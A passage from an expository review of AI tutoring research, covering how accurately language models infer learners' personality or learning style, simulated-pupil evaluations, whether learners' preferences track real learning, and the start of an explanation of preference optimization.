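| 71% | 66.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 66.6 | +0.6 |
| 90% | 67.3 | +1.3 |
| 100% | 68.0 | +2.0 |

A tutor that infers traits correctly 80% of the time achieves less than a third of the possible gain from adapting to them. One that is correct 60% of the time guesses traits better than chance, but its students learn less than they would if it ignored traits.

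The tutor must be this accurate because a mistaken move loses more points than a correct one gains. Moving a group B learner to method 2 adds 4 points, while moving a group A learner there loses 10. To break even, at least 10 of every 14 learners the tutor moves must belong to group B. If only a fifth of learners were in group B, the tutor would need to be 91% accurate, because there would be many more group A learners to misplace.

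In other examples, the tutor can be less accurate and still help. If two methods are equally good on average and a wrong choice harms learning as much as a right one helps, any accuracy above 50% improves learning. With the average effects for expertise reversal and equal numbers of beginners and advanced students, the tutor needs to be right more than about 54% of the time. For most traits, though, researchers have seldom found a group that does better with a different method, and without such a group even perfect accuracy would not improve learning.

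A tutor could avoid losses by using method 1 unless it was more than 71% sure that a learner belonged to group B. But its confidence would need to match its actual accuracy. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which asking GPT-4 how confident it was produced unreliable figures and made its personality predictions worse.

### Inferring learning styles from chat

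*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a learning style from a problem-solving conversation. The researchers recruited 270 undergraduates, who filled in a questionnaire and then worked through an open-ended problem with a chatbot. They kept 153 and excluded the rest, mostly for incomplete records or superficial conversations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then used each conversation to classify the student as active or reflective, sensing or intuitive, and sequential or global. Roughly, these categories describe whether people prefer trying things out or thinking them over, facts or abstractions, and small steps or the big picture.

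About 75% of the students were sensing learners, so a program that gave everyone this label would be right about 75% of the time. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and Gemini 73%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it gives both types equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. On this measure, the models scored between 46% and 59% across all the tests.

Some labels did contain information. GPT-4o labeled 21 students global learners and was right about 13 (62%), although only 36% of the sample were global learners. It labeled 29 students intuitive and was right about 11 (38%). Neither result reaches the 10 in 14 (71%) needed in the worked example.

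The models' labels differed most on whether students were active or reflective. The sample was split almost evenly between the two, but GPT-4o labeled about 80% of the students reflective and Gemini labeled 97% of them active. A student's label would therefore have depended mainly on which model the tutor used. Giving the models 60 labeled examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o then switched to favoring the active label, and it also failed to identify any of the 39 intuitive learners.

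Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But what they can infer is limited, because ten or so messages about cybersecurity may contain little information about how someone likes to learn.

### Inferring personality from chat

How much a chatbot learns about someone's personality depends on what they talk about. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, randomly assigned 566 adults to GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. Each person sent 15 messages and then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. The chatbot's scores had an average correlation with the questionnaire of 0.44 when it was told to draw out personality without revealing its purpose, 0.22 when it was told only to get to know the person, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant.

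Converting these correlations to the share of students the tutor places correctly allows a comparison with the 71% bar. If real and inferred scores follow a normal distribution and the tutor splits students at the median into "high" and "low", that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

| Source of the personality scores | Correlation with questionnaire | Placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
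| Ordinary assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| Chatbot getting to know the person (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Interviews about recent experiences, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |
| Chatbot probing for personality (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |
| Twenty guided conversations (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |
| Needed to break even in the worked example | 0.62 | 71% |

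A tutor is probably most like the ordinary assistant, since students come to it for help with a subject. The figures slightly understate how well the models detect the underlying traits, because questionnaires also contain errors. Correcting for those errors would raise 65% to perhaps 67%.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three language models on interviews in which Americans described recent emotional and social experiences. Such interviews should reveal more about personality than a chemistry lesson would, but no correlation between a model's scores for a whole trait and the questionnaire scores exceeded 0.25. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which accounts for some of the disagreement. One of OpenAI's smaller models gave almost the same answers when it scored the interviews three times, so a developer who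 checked only for consistency would think it worked well.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlations in the table, though from only 33 people. Participants had 20 short conversations with questions chosen to reveal personality, such as whether they would rather spend the evening alone or call a friend after a tiring day. They rated the resulting profiles about as accurate as those from a questionnaire (4 out of 5 for each), even though the two agreed only moderately. So if a student feels that an AI tutor has judged her personality correctly, that is weak evidence that it has.

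Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The models often did better than chance. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61% and that longer chat histories gave better results. The models struggled with conscientiousness, which a tutor might particularly want to know about because it includes being organized and persistent.

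Accuracy for extraversion improved by 44% over the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. A general assistant that also helps with homework may therefore learn much more about a student's personality than a dedicated tutor. Cögendez and colleagues consider this a privacy risk, because others could use the information to manipulate people. Secret inference is also a problem for teaching, because a student can't correct a label she doesn't know about.

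Other studies report less favorable results than Wright and colleagues. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four smaller models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and found no combination of model and instructions that was consistently reliable. They also describe a study of 155 Czech participants in which participants' partners, and even outside raters, judged personality better than GPT-4 did. The results may differ partly because Wright and colleagues used rich personal narratives and got their best results by averaging the scores of several models.

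In the Czech study, GPT-4 often rated people "high" on a trait and rarely "low". Zhu and colleagues also found that models rated too many people high in conscientiousness. A tutor with this bias would tend to overlook disorganized students, the group it would most need to identify if it offered them extra structure.

Even when mistakes do little harm, poor inference reduces the benefit of adapting. If two methods are equally good on average, the gain is proportional to the correlation between the inferred and real trait. For a trait as influential as reasoning ability was in the experiment on scientific method, adapting would add about 0.04 SD if the trait were measured perfectly, 0.02 SD if the correlation were 0.44, and 0.005 SD if it were 0.12.

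A developer could avoid much of this loss by giving students a questionnaire, which takes a few minutes. Twenty guided conversations take longer and are less accurate when judged against the questionnaire. Inferring traits from chat is most useful when students won't fill in a questionnaire or when their answers would be unreliable.

Temporary states such as confusion are easier for a tutor to check than traits. If Ines seems to have misunderstood parallel circuits, her tutor can find out within a minute by giving her a problem, but it has no similarly quick test for whether she is introverted. Adak and colleagues suggest that states such as confusion and frustration may be more useful for adaptation than an estimate of mastery alone, though they are harder to infer and track.

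### PATS and its personality-matched tutor

*PATS* shows how a developer might use a personality profile. It begins with an analysis of 281 conversations from a classroom trial of a GPT-4o writing tutor at a high school in Verona, Italy, where Big Five scores were available for 110 students. The tutor mostly just answered questions, whatever the student's personality.

They then reviewed research on personality and education and drew up a table of 17 teaching strategies, matched to high and low scores on each of the five traits. An anxious student gets encouragement, structured instruction and reassurance that mistakes are normal. A talkative student gets a friendly tone and role-play, and a disorganized student gets small steps, games and frequent short quizzes.

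The system teaches in four steps:

1. A component called the Strategizer reads the pupil's profile and the conversation so far, and picks one trait to act on.
2. It selects one or more strategies from the table for that trait and writes a plan for using them in the current lesson.
3. A second component, the Responder, writes the next message. It receives the plan, the profile, the last four messages and a summary of anything earlier.
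4. The Strategizer checks whether the plan is complete. If it is, the system chooses a new strategy or ends the lesson.

The evidence behind the table is weak. Much of it concerns what students with different personalities prefer or how well they do in general, rather than which method teaches them more. The review even draws on 2006 work by Massa and Mayer, whose electronics experiments that year found no benefit from matching help screens to learners.

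The researchers tested the system on third graders played by a language model. Five traits with two levels each gave 32 possible personalities, and a simulated pupil with each personality described ten cartoon pictures and discussed ten stories. The researchers compared the system with two simpler tutors. One had basic teaching instructions, and the other also had the pupil's personality profile but no strategies.

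Three language models compared the conversations in pairs and significantly preferred PATS to both alternatives. A group of educators recruited online also preferred it, but they agreed little with one another, and only 42% of those recruited passed the attention checks. The researchers then hired four expert teachers for a smaller comparison. The teachers and models preferred PATS to the basic tutor in 85% to 90% of pairs for motivation and support, and in 75% to 85% for suiting the pupil's personality. PATS also did better than the tutor that had only the profile.

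Each of these percentages is based on just 20 pairs of conversations. More importantly, no real pupils took part in the test, so the percentages measure how good the teaching looked, not how much pupils learned.

The comparison also can't show that matching made the difference. The tutor with only the profile lacked both the list of strategies and the planning step, and either could improve a conversation with any pupil. Encouragement and step-by-step help made up about 60% of the strategies the system used. A better comparison would give the same system the wrong profile. If teachers liked those conversations just as much, the difference would be due to planning and encouragement, which a developer could provide to every pupil.

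The test also left out inference, because the system received each pupil's exact profile. The results therefore show what might happen if a tutor never misjudged a pupil.

### Why simulated pupils can't settle the question

A model playing an anxious pupil will probably respond well to encouragement, because it was trained on a great deal of advice that anxious children need it. The tutor chooses encouragement because its table contains the same advice, and a model acting as judge was probably trained on that advice too. The simulated pupil, the tutor and the judge can therefore all confirm the assumption without anyone checking it with real children.

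The same method could easily seem to confirm the matching hypothesis for learning styles. If a developer told a model to play a visual learner, it would probably do well with diagrams and poorly with text, because that is how people describe visual learners. Matched teaching would then appear to work, whether or not it helps real students.

Adak and colleagues call one part of this problem profile leakage, where the description of a simulated learner directly determines its answers, which exaggerates the benefit of adapting to that description. They call another part simulator–judge circularity, where the same or closely related models simulate the student and assess the tutor. The judges in the PATS experiment came from three different companies, which reduces the risk that they shared one model's quirks. However, all three may still share biases from training on similar text.

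Simulated learners can also be too easy to teach. Some express confusion without a real gap in knowledge, then recover unrealistically fast. Others draw on knowledge the pupil they are playing shouldn't have. Adak and colleagues cite one study in which teachers noticed unrealistic attentiveness, language and emotions in simulated students, and another which found that simulated students made different mistakes from real students and learned differently.

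Simulations are still useful for checking whether a tutor follows its instructions. In a sample of 100 conversations, three of the PATS researchers judged that the system had used an intended strategy 94.6% of the time. A developer should know this before trying the tutor on children, but it doesn't show whether the strategy helps them.

### Whether models use what they know about a learner

A tutor could have an accurate description of a student and still teach her the same way it teaches everyone else. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested for this using 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with tutoring software while their parents helped. They asked three language models to suggest what the parent should say next, then repeated the request after removing one of five pieces of information, such as the child's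 errors or the skills involved in the current step.

Removing information made a significant difference in only one of 15 tests, the one that removed the child's mistakes from Llama3-70B's input. That result may be luck, because 15 tests have a roughly even chance of producing at least one significant result when no real difference exists.

But the test could easily miss small changes. It compared the difference between responses with and without a piece of information to the typical difference between responses picked at random from all 75 moments. Because both versions of a suggestion were about the same equation, they could differ noticeably and still count as unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that more information about the child did not transform these models' advice, but it can't show that the information had no effect.

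*Learning Context Matters* found a clearer response in a newer model, GPT-5.2. The researchers created 50 fictional calculus students with realistic combinations of motivation and study habits. For each student, they repeatedly asked the model to choose five of 22 teaching strategies, with and without the student's profile. They also asked two calculus instructors which strategies they would choose for such students.

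The profile moved the model's choices closer to the instructors' in all 50 cases. The model relied heavily on worked examples and guided practice without the profile, but chose strategies such as setting goals more often when it had one. The instructors still gave much more weight to the individual student than the model did.

To see which details influenced the model, the researchers then described one student with 23 characteristics, including eight irrelevant ones such as having two siblings, and removed them one at a time. A characteristic's influence was almost unrelated to how important the instructors thought it was (a correlation of 0.11). An interest in crossword puzzles could change the plan substantially, while the student's use of critical thinking had little effect.

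With only 23 characteristics, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5. The instructors are also an imperfect standard, because on average they agreed on only about two of their five strategies, and nobody tested whether students would learn more from their plans. Still, the result is a warning to developers who add everything they know about a student to the tutor's instructions, because each extra detail might change the lesson for no good reason.

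Models also adapt more easily to some personalities than others. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue (2026)*, two language models used a five-point scale to rate how well chatbots adapted to users' traits. Chatbots that had to infer the trait achieved about 40% of the improvement made by chatbots that already knew it. Knowing that a user was extraverted raised the rating by 2.7 points, compared with at most 0.35 for an introverted user. The chatbots mainly mirrored energy and emotion, so they had little to copy from a reserved person. This is discouraging for personality-matched tutoring, because one of its hoped-for benefits is reaching quiet students whom teachers overlook.

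Even a good adaptation may not last. Adak and colleagues cite research in which tutors told to teach Spanish at a certain level drifted away from that level over long conversations.

### What studies with real learners have measured

Researchers rarely test personalization all the way through to learning. In the audit by Adak and colleagues, only nine of 88 studies went from an estimate of the learner to a later outcome. That count is generous, because it includes Borchers and Shou's experiment, in which no student received the models' advice.

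Adak and colleagues also ranked the studies by the strongest evidence each one provided about learners:

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A component works or gives suitable responses | 12 |
| The teaching meets standards of quality | 49 |
| The tutor affects a later task or conversation | 17 |
| Real people learn from the tutor | 9 |
| Real people apply the learning to something new or retain it later | 1 |

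The PATS experiment isn't among the 88, but it would belong on the second level. A lower level limits what anyone can conclude about whether the tutor works. It doesn't make a study bad, since a team that builds a better simulated student may never intend to measure learning.

Only ten studies measured human learning. Of these, only the Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues used a tutor that estimated something about each learner, and that tutor tracked progress in Python rather than personality or learning style. The one study that tested transfer or delayed retention, an experiment with mathematics practice, did not explicitly model the learner.

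None of the 88 studies is a randomised trial showing whether people learn more from a language-model tutor that adapts to their traits. The audit covers work up to August 2026 and isn't exhaustive, so it may have missed such a trial. But the case for these tutors currently rests on evidence about separate steps, and that evidence is weak for most of them.

Researchers could test whether matching teaching style to personality improves learning by randomly assigning students to chatbots with different styles. Students would complete a personality questionnaire before the course and take an exam without the tutor some weeks after it ends. This would show whether any personality group learned more from a style that was worse for everyone else. To test inference as well, researchers could add a group whose tutor inferred each student's personality from chat and chose a style to match, then compare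 its results with those of the best single style. Detecting a 0.15 SD difference in a style's advantage between two personality groups would take about 5,600 students, roughly seven times as many as Chung and colleagues analyzed.

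## Do learners prefer what helps them learn?

If an AI tutor can't infer what suits a student, its developer could let the student choose. Students know what they enjoy, and a chatbot can switch from questions to explanations, or from hard problems to easy ones, as soon as they ask. This would work well if students tended to choose the teaching that helps them most.

### Four ways to judge a lesson

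Suppose Ines spends an hour on parallel circuits with her tutor. A researcher could judge the lesson by four measures:

- liking: whether she enjoyed it and would choose another lesson like it
- felt learning: how much she thinks she learned
- practice performance: how many problems she solved while the tutor was there to help
- lasting learning: her score on an unassisted delayed test

These four measures can give different results. Ines could enjoy a lesson full of jokes without thinking she learned much. She could also follow every step of a clear explanation, feel sure she understands it, solve five problems with hints, and find a week later that she can't start a sixth. Developers are still tempted to substitute the first three measures for the fourth because they can collect them the same day at almost no cost.

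Learners may approve of help that doesn't raise their scores. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) reports on 885 college students who were training to be tutors. In seven short online lessons, some of them could request feedback from GPT-3.5 on a practice answer. Of the 332 who rated this feedback, 312 (94%) called it helpful. Yet learners who had the option scored no better on the end-of-lesson test than learners without it. The estimated effect was −0.08 SD, with a 95% range of −0.17 to +0.01.

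Many learners who had the option of feedback never received any, so it may still have helped some of those who used it. Stronger learners were more likely to request it, and after adjusting for this, Thomas and colleagues found a significant benefit in two of the seven lessons, which a developer could not have identified from the 94% approval rate.

### Why effective practice can feel worse

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory. Three of them are easy to build into a tutor:

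- Spacing means spreading practice over several days. Ines forgets a little between sessions and has to recall it each time.
- Mixing, or interleaving, means putting different kinds of problem in one session. After ten series circuits in a row, she can apply the same rule without thinking. If some of the circuits are parallel, she has to work out which rule applies, as she would in an exam.
- Self-testing means answering from memory instead of reading the explanation again.

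In *Learning Concepts and Categories* (2008), Nate Kornell and Bjork tested mixing by showing 120 people several paintings by each of 12 artists. For half the artists, the paintings appeared one after another, and for the rest they appeared among other artists' work. Participants then tried to name the artists of paintings they hadn't seen before. Most did better with the artists whose work had been mixed, but even after taking this test, most said that seeing each artist's paintings together had been at least as effective.

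People can't inspect their own memories, so they use clues, such as how easily they take in the material, to judge how well they are learning. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, cite experiments in which print size and a speaker's fluency influenced people's predictions of what they would remember, though neither matters much for long-term learning.

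A student might avoid a harder study method because she doesn't want to make the effort, even though she knows it works, or because she thinks the effort is a sign that it isn't working. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues tested which explanation is right. Participants tried two ways of studying, rated both, and chose one for future use. One experiment compared mixed practice with practice on one category at a time, and two compared self-testing with studying the material again. In all three, people who found a method more effortful tended to think they learned less from it, and were therefore less likely to choose it. In the experiment that measured long-term memory, those who chose the more effortful method remembered more.

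Explaining why self-testing feels hard can help if students mistake effort for failure, but it probably won't change much if they simply dislike effort. These results favor the first possibility, though the researchers didn't randomly vary how much effort people felt. Students struggling with the material for other reasons might have rated a method as both tiring and ineffective.

Difficulty isn't a reliable sign of learning either. Research on expertise reversal has found that beginners usually learn more with extra guidance. Mixed practice won't help Ines much if she can't yet solve either kind of circuit, so a developer can't build a good tutor just by doing the opposite of what students ask for.

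### Felt and actual learning in physics classes

An AI tutor often has to choose between showing a student how to solve a problem and having her try it first. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared these two approaches in introductory physics courses at Harvard.

The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two consecutive classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In each class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers. The other group attempted the same problems in small groups, with help from the instructor, before seeing the same solutions. The groups switched methods for the second class. Both groups used the same handouts and slides, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials.

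At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes rated their learning 0.56 SD lower than students in the lectures did, but they scored 0.46 SD higher on the test, enough to move a student from the middle of the lecture group to about the 68th percentile. Students also rated the quality of teaching higher in the lectures and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way.

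The Teaching Professor's *Can Students Misjudge Their Own Learning?* describes follow-up interviews with 17 of the students. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. They called the active class disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. This worry is partly reasonable, since a student who practices an error without correction can learn it. But in the experiment, the instructor gave a full solution after every problem.

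Students took the test immediately after class, so the experiment can't show how long the advantage lasted. The experiment took place in the twelfth week of courses that normally combined lectures with quizzes and occasional questions. Students had little time to get used to the new format and may have given it low ratings partly because it was unfamiliar.

But students in active classes can also rate their learning lower over a whole course. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This evidence is weaker because the study compared existing classes, which could have differed in other ways. The researchers attribute the lower ratings partly to how instructors ran the activities.

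Medical students had the opposite reaction in a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. They felt they learned more in active sessions than in lectures, on all four survey questions and on both teaching days. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better judges of their own learning because they had already completed a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school. The different subject matter could also explain the result.

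In the Harvard data, students who already knew more physics gave ratings that matched their test scores more closely, which offers some support for the idea that experience improves judgment. If this holds more widely, a tutor should give a student's opinion of a method more weight as she learns the subject.

### Learning styles and predictions of memory

Misplaced confidence may also help explain why so many people believe in learning styles. In *Learning style, judgements of learning, and learning of verbal and visual information* (Knoll, Otani and colleagues, 2017), participants completed a questionnaire about their preference for words or images. They then studied pairs of words and pairs of pictures, and predicted how well they would remember them.

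The more strongly people preferred pictures or words, the more confident they were about remembering material in that format. But their preferences were unrelated to how much they remembered, and they didn't predict their own memory any more accurately in their preferred format.

A student who says that diagrams work better for her may therefore be reporting her experience honestly. Each time she studies a diagram, she feels she is learning it well, and she has no reason to doubt the feeling unless she later compares her test results on diagrams and text. The experiment with false learning-style labels suggests that such beliefs can sometimes affect scores too, but Knoll and colleagues found no sign of this.

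### Practice with an unrestricted chatbot

A student using a chatbot has an even stronger reason to think she is learning, because she keeps getting right answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of chatbot help in mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025).

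Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, an interface much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

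*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for the pupils in its main analysis:

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| How well pupils thought they did in the exam, compared with no AI | | About the same | Better |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, or 0.2 SD. Pupils who used it didn't think they had learned less or done worse than pupils without AI. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its estimated effect on the exam was close to zero (95% range about −0.11 to +0.08 SD). Its users still thought they had done better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that high-achieving pupils were overoptimistic too.

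The harm most likely came from pupils letting GPT Base do the work for them. In the fourth session, 36% of their opening messages asked for the answer, and another 26% repeated the question. By then, pupils using GPT Tutor most often opened with their own attempt at an answer. GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. However, pupils did not do clearly worse on the exam questions that matched the problems where it made more reasoning errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a pupil who copies a correct answer still misses the practice.

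After the exam, the researchers asked pupils how many of the exam's 30 minutes they would have given up to have AI help. Pupils who had used GPT Base would have given up 2.2 minutes more than pupils without AI, and GPT Tutor users 3.7 minutes more. Their answers show how much they valued the help, but aren't evidence that they misjudged their learning, because pupils who knew they had learned nothing would have had the most reason to want help in the exam.

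The exam came right after practice, so this experiment didn't measure lasting learning either. It does show that practice performance can be misleading within a single lesson. Giving every pupil hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm, without any estimate of their traits.

### Whether students learn more from a tutor they like to use

The best argument for following preferences is that a tutor nobody uses teaches nothing. A slightly less effective lesson could produce more learning if students spend longer on it:

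**Total learning = learning per hour × hours of use**

Suppose a demanding tutor raises Ines's test score by 10 points for each hour she uses it, and a more enjoyable one raises it by 8. She will learn more from the enjoyable tutor if she uses it more than 25% longer, ignoring what else she could have done with the extra time. At home, where she can stop whenever she likes, that is quite possible. In a 45-minute class, she can't add any time, so enjoyment helps only if it makes her pay more attention or try harder.

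The extra hours must also produce more learning than whatever they replace. In the Turkish experiment, pupils learned less when GPT Base replaced ordinary practice, so using it for longer would probably have reduced their learning further.

#### Lessons built around students' interests

Candace Walkington tested a kind of personalization that students might like but that doesn't necessarily make the work easier. *Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests* (2013) describes her experiment with 145 ninth graders learning algebra with tutoring software. In one unit, half got story problems about their interests outside school, such as sports or music, while the other half got the software's normal story problems, which used the same mathematics.

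Students with the personalized stories solved problems faster and more accurately. The benefit was greatest for writing equations from the stories and for students who had been struggling. In a later unit, when everyone had normal stories again, those who had received personalized ones were still better at writing equations. This is good evidence that personalization did more than make one set of problems easier to read.

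Both groups used the same software, so the gain probably came from the stories. But the experiment doesn't show that each student needed stories about her own interests, because the normal stories may have been dull or unfamiliar. Testing this would take a third group given the same well-written stories about things most teenagers know, such as phones or films. If that group did as well as the group with personalized stories, a developer could write one better set of problems for everyone instead of tailoring them to each student.

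Appealing to a learner's interests can also distract from the lesson. An AI tutor trying to personalize could easily add interesting but irrelevant material, and lessons are better without it. If Ines likes music, a problem about the resistance of two loudspeakers uses her interest to teach the physics, but an anecdote about her favorite band before each problem gives her more to read without teaching her anything about circuits.

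#### Google's Learn Your Way

Google's Learn Your Way uses AI to rewrite textbook chapters to suit a student's school grade and interests. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), Google's LearnLM team reports a trial with 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. Half studied a chapter about the adolescent brain with Learn Your Way, and half read it in an ordinary digital reader. On a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group averaged 78%, compared with 67% for the other group. In the Learn Your Way group, 93% said they would want to use the tool again, compared with 67% of the digital reader group.

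Students liked Learn Your Way more than the digital reader and also learned more from it, and the delayed test makes this result more convincing. But besides changing the examples, Learn Your Way offered quizzes, questions within the text, narrated slides, audio lessons and diagrams of how the ideas fit together, none of which the digital reader had. Self-testing alone could have produced a large part of the gain, and a developer can offer quizzes to everyone without asking about their interests.

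To measure what personalization added, Google would need a larger trial in which both groups had all these features and only the examples differed.

#### When children hardly use the tutor

Whether students use a tutor can matter more than any detail of how it teaches. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which Stanford researchers tested an AI reading tutor with elementary school children. Schools or after-school programs were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. Some children worked alone, and others in small groups with a human tutor who encouraged them and solved technical problems but didn't teach reading.

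| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Human tutors | After-school staff | Middle school students |
| Children working alone who ever used the AI tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average weekly use when working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a human tutor | About 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra use over the whole trial | About 22 minutes | About 98 minutes |

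Children with human tutors also read 71% more stories in District A and 80% more in District B, even though check-ins and discussion took up about half of each session. But their reading scores didn't improve. The estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

These trials support the first half of the engagement argument, that students won't benefit from a tutor they don't use. They can't show whether the second half, that more use leads to more learning, is also true, because use increased so little. The software's maker says children usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit, and even with a human tutor, students averaged far less.

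The trials also cast some doubt on what a more likable tutor could have achieved. Children working alone used the software in only four or five weeks of the whole trial. In those weeks, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 minutes in District B. A tutor's tone and stories can't affect a child who never opens the program, so the most useful change may have been to make sure that the scheduled sessions took place. The children who did use it tended to be stronger readers already, rather than those who most needed the practice.

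#### Adapting prompts for engagement

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to increase engagement by changing how a chatbot tutored Dutch high school students. Their system chose among 20 sets of instructions for the chatbot. For example, one set told it to ask questions without revealing the answer, and another to have students explain the topic to it. The system based its choice on the school subject and topic, and had no information about the individual student.

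The researchers first trained the adaptive system on conversations with simulated students, using another language model to score the quality of the teaching. In simulation, the system scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's usual instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned 359 real students to one or the other. Over 656 conversations, the advantage disappeared, with scores of 0.565 for the adaptive system and 0.569 for the usual instructions.

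Students went on to do practice exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the system used the instructions it rated best, and after 19.6% with the usual ones. The figure was 28.1% when the system chose more randomly among its instructions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Too few students did exercises for the researchers to measure learning well.

In longer conversations, students with the adaptive system exchanged about three fewer messages. Chang and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but students could have stopped sooner because they lost interest. In the Taipei Python course, by contrast, the researchers treated more time and more attempts as signs of engagement. Without a test of learning, a developer can describe either more or less use as a success.

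In simulation, the system often had students explain the topic, which takes a lot of effort. With real students, it shifted toward a "coach" that begins each reply with praise and guides them step by step. The language model that judged the conversations gave the coach better scores. The coach may have been the better choice for these students, who perhaps needed more guidance than the simulated ones, but nobody compared how much they learned from the two approaches.

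### When to follow a learner's preference

A preference is most useful when the student knows something the tutor doesn't and the choice doesn't reduce how much she has to think. Ines knows whether she would rather calculate currents in a guitar amplifier or a bicycle lamp. If both problems require the same steps, the tutor can let her choose. It can also let her choose between a brisk tone and a chatty one, as long as the chatty version doesn't obscure the explanation.

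Accessibility is an even clearer case. A student who can't read small print or follow fast speech can report this more reliably than an algorithm can infer it, and she can't learn from a lesson she can't see or hear. But the right accommodation also depends on what the lesson is meant to teach. Reading a circuits problem aloud to a weak reader lets her practice physics, while reading every passage aloud in a reading course takes away her reading practice.

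A student's willingness to continue also matters, and her behavior is better evidence of it than what she says. If Ines has stopped opening the tutor, an easier start, a shorter session or a reminder from a teacher may be worth trying, even if each minute teaches her slightly less. The developer can then check whether she comes back and, later, whether she has learned more.

Preference is a much poorer guide to how much help to give and how hard the problems should be. Students judge these mainly by how the lesson feels, and in the Harvard experiment the lecture felt better but taught less. Asking for the answer is also the quickest way to finish a problem, so a tutor that always gives it takes away the student's practice. The tutor should decide how much help to give mainly from what Ines can do alone, which it could check, for instance, by setting her a short problem without hints every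 few days.

The tutor should still take her complaints seriously. If she says a problem is too hard, she may have misread useful effort as failure, or she may be missing something she needs to know. The tutor can check by asking her to solve a simpler part of the problem. If she can, a small hint is probably enough; otherwise, she needs an explanation or a worked example.

The tutor can also explain why it isn't giving the answer yet. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* advises teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning, but a student can also struggle because she is lost. It would be more accurate to say that useful practice often feels harder than rereading, and then show her the results of both. After seeing the results of the Harvard experiment, 14 of the 17 students interviewed said these would change how they studied.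 An AI tutor could make the same point with Ines's own scores by having her reread one topic, test herself on another, and take a quiz on both a week later.

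## What happens when a tutor is trained on preferences?

Training a tutor on many students' choices affects every later reply, including replies to students who never expressed a preference, whereas a student's request for the answer affects only one reply. Companies already train general chatbots partly this way, and many AI tutors run on the same models.

### How preference optimization works

Preference optimization means training a model to give the replies that raters choose over alternatives. Suppose Ines asks her tutor what happens when she adds a second resistor in parallel. The tutor could give her a fluent explanation, or it could ask her to predict the effect on the current first. Training usually goes like this:

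1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A rater picks the better one. The rater may be a user, a teacher or another AI model.
3. From thousands of such choices, the developer estimates a reward, a number that is higher for replies raters tend to choose.
4. Further training shifts the model toward replies with a high reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. The Bradley–Terry model links the rewards of replies A and B to the chance that a rater picks A:

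**P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]**

If raters choose the explanation over the question 70% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

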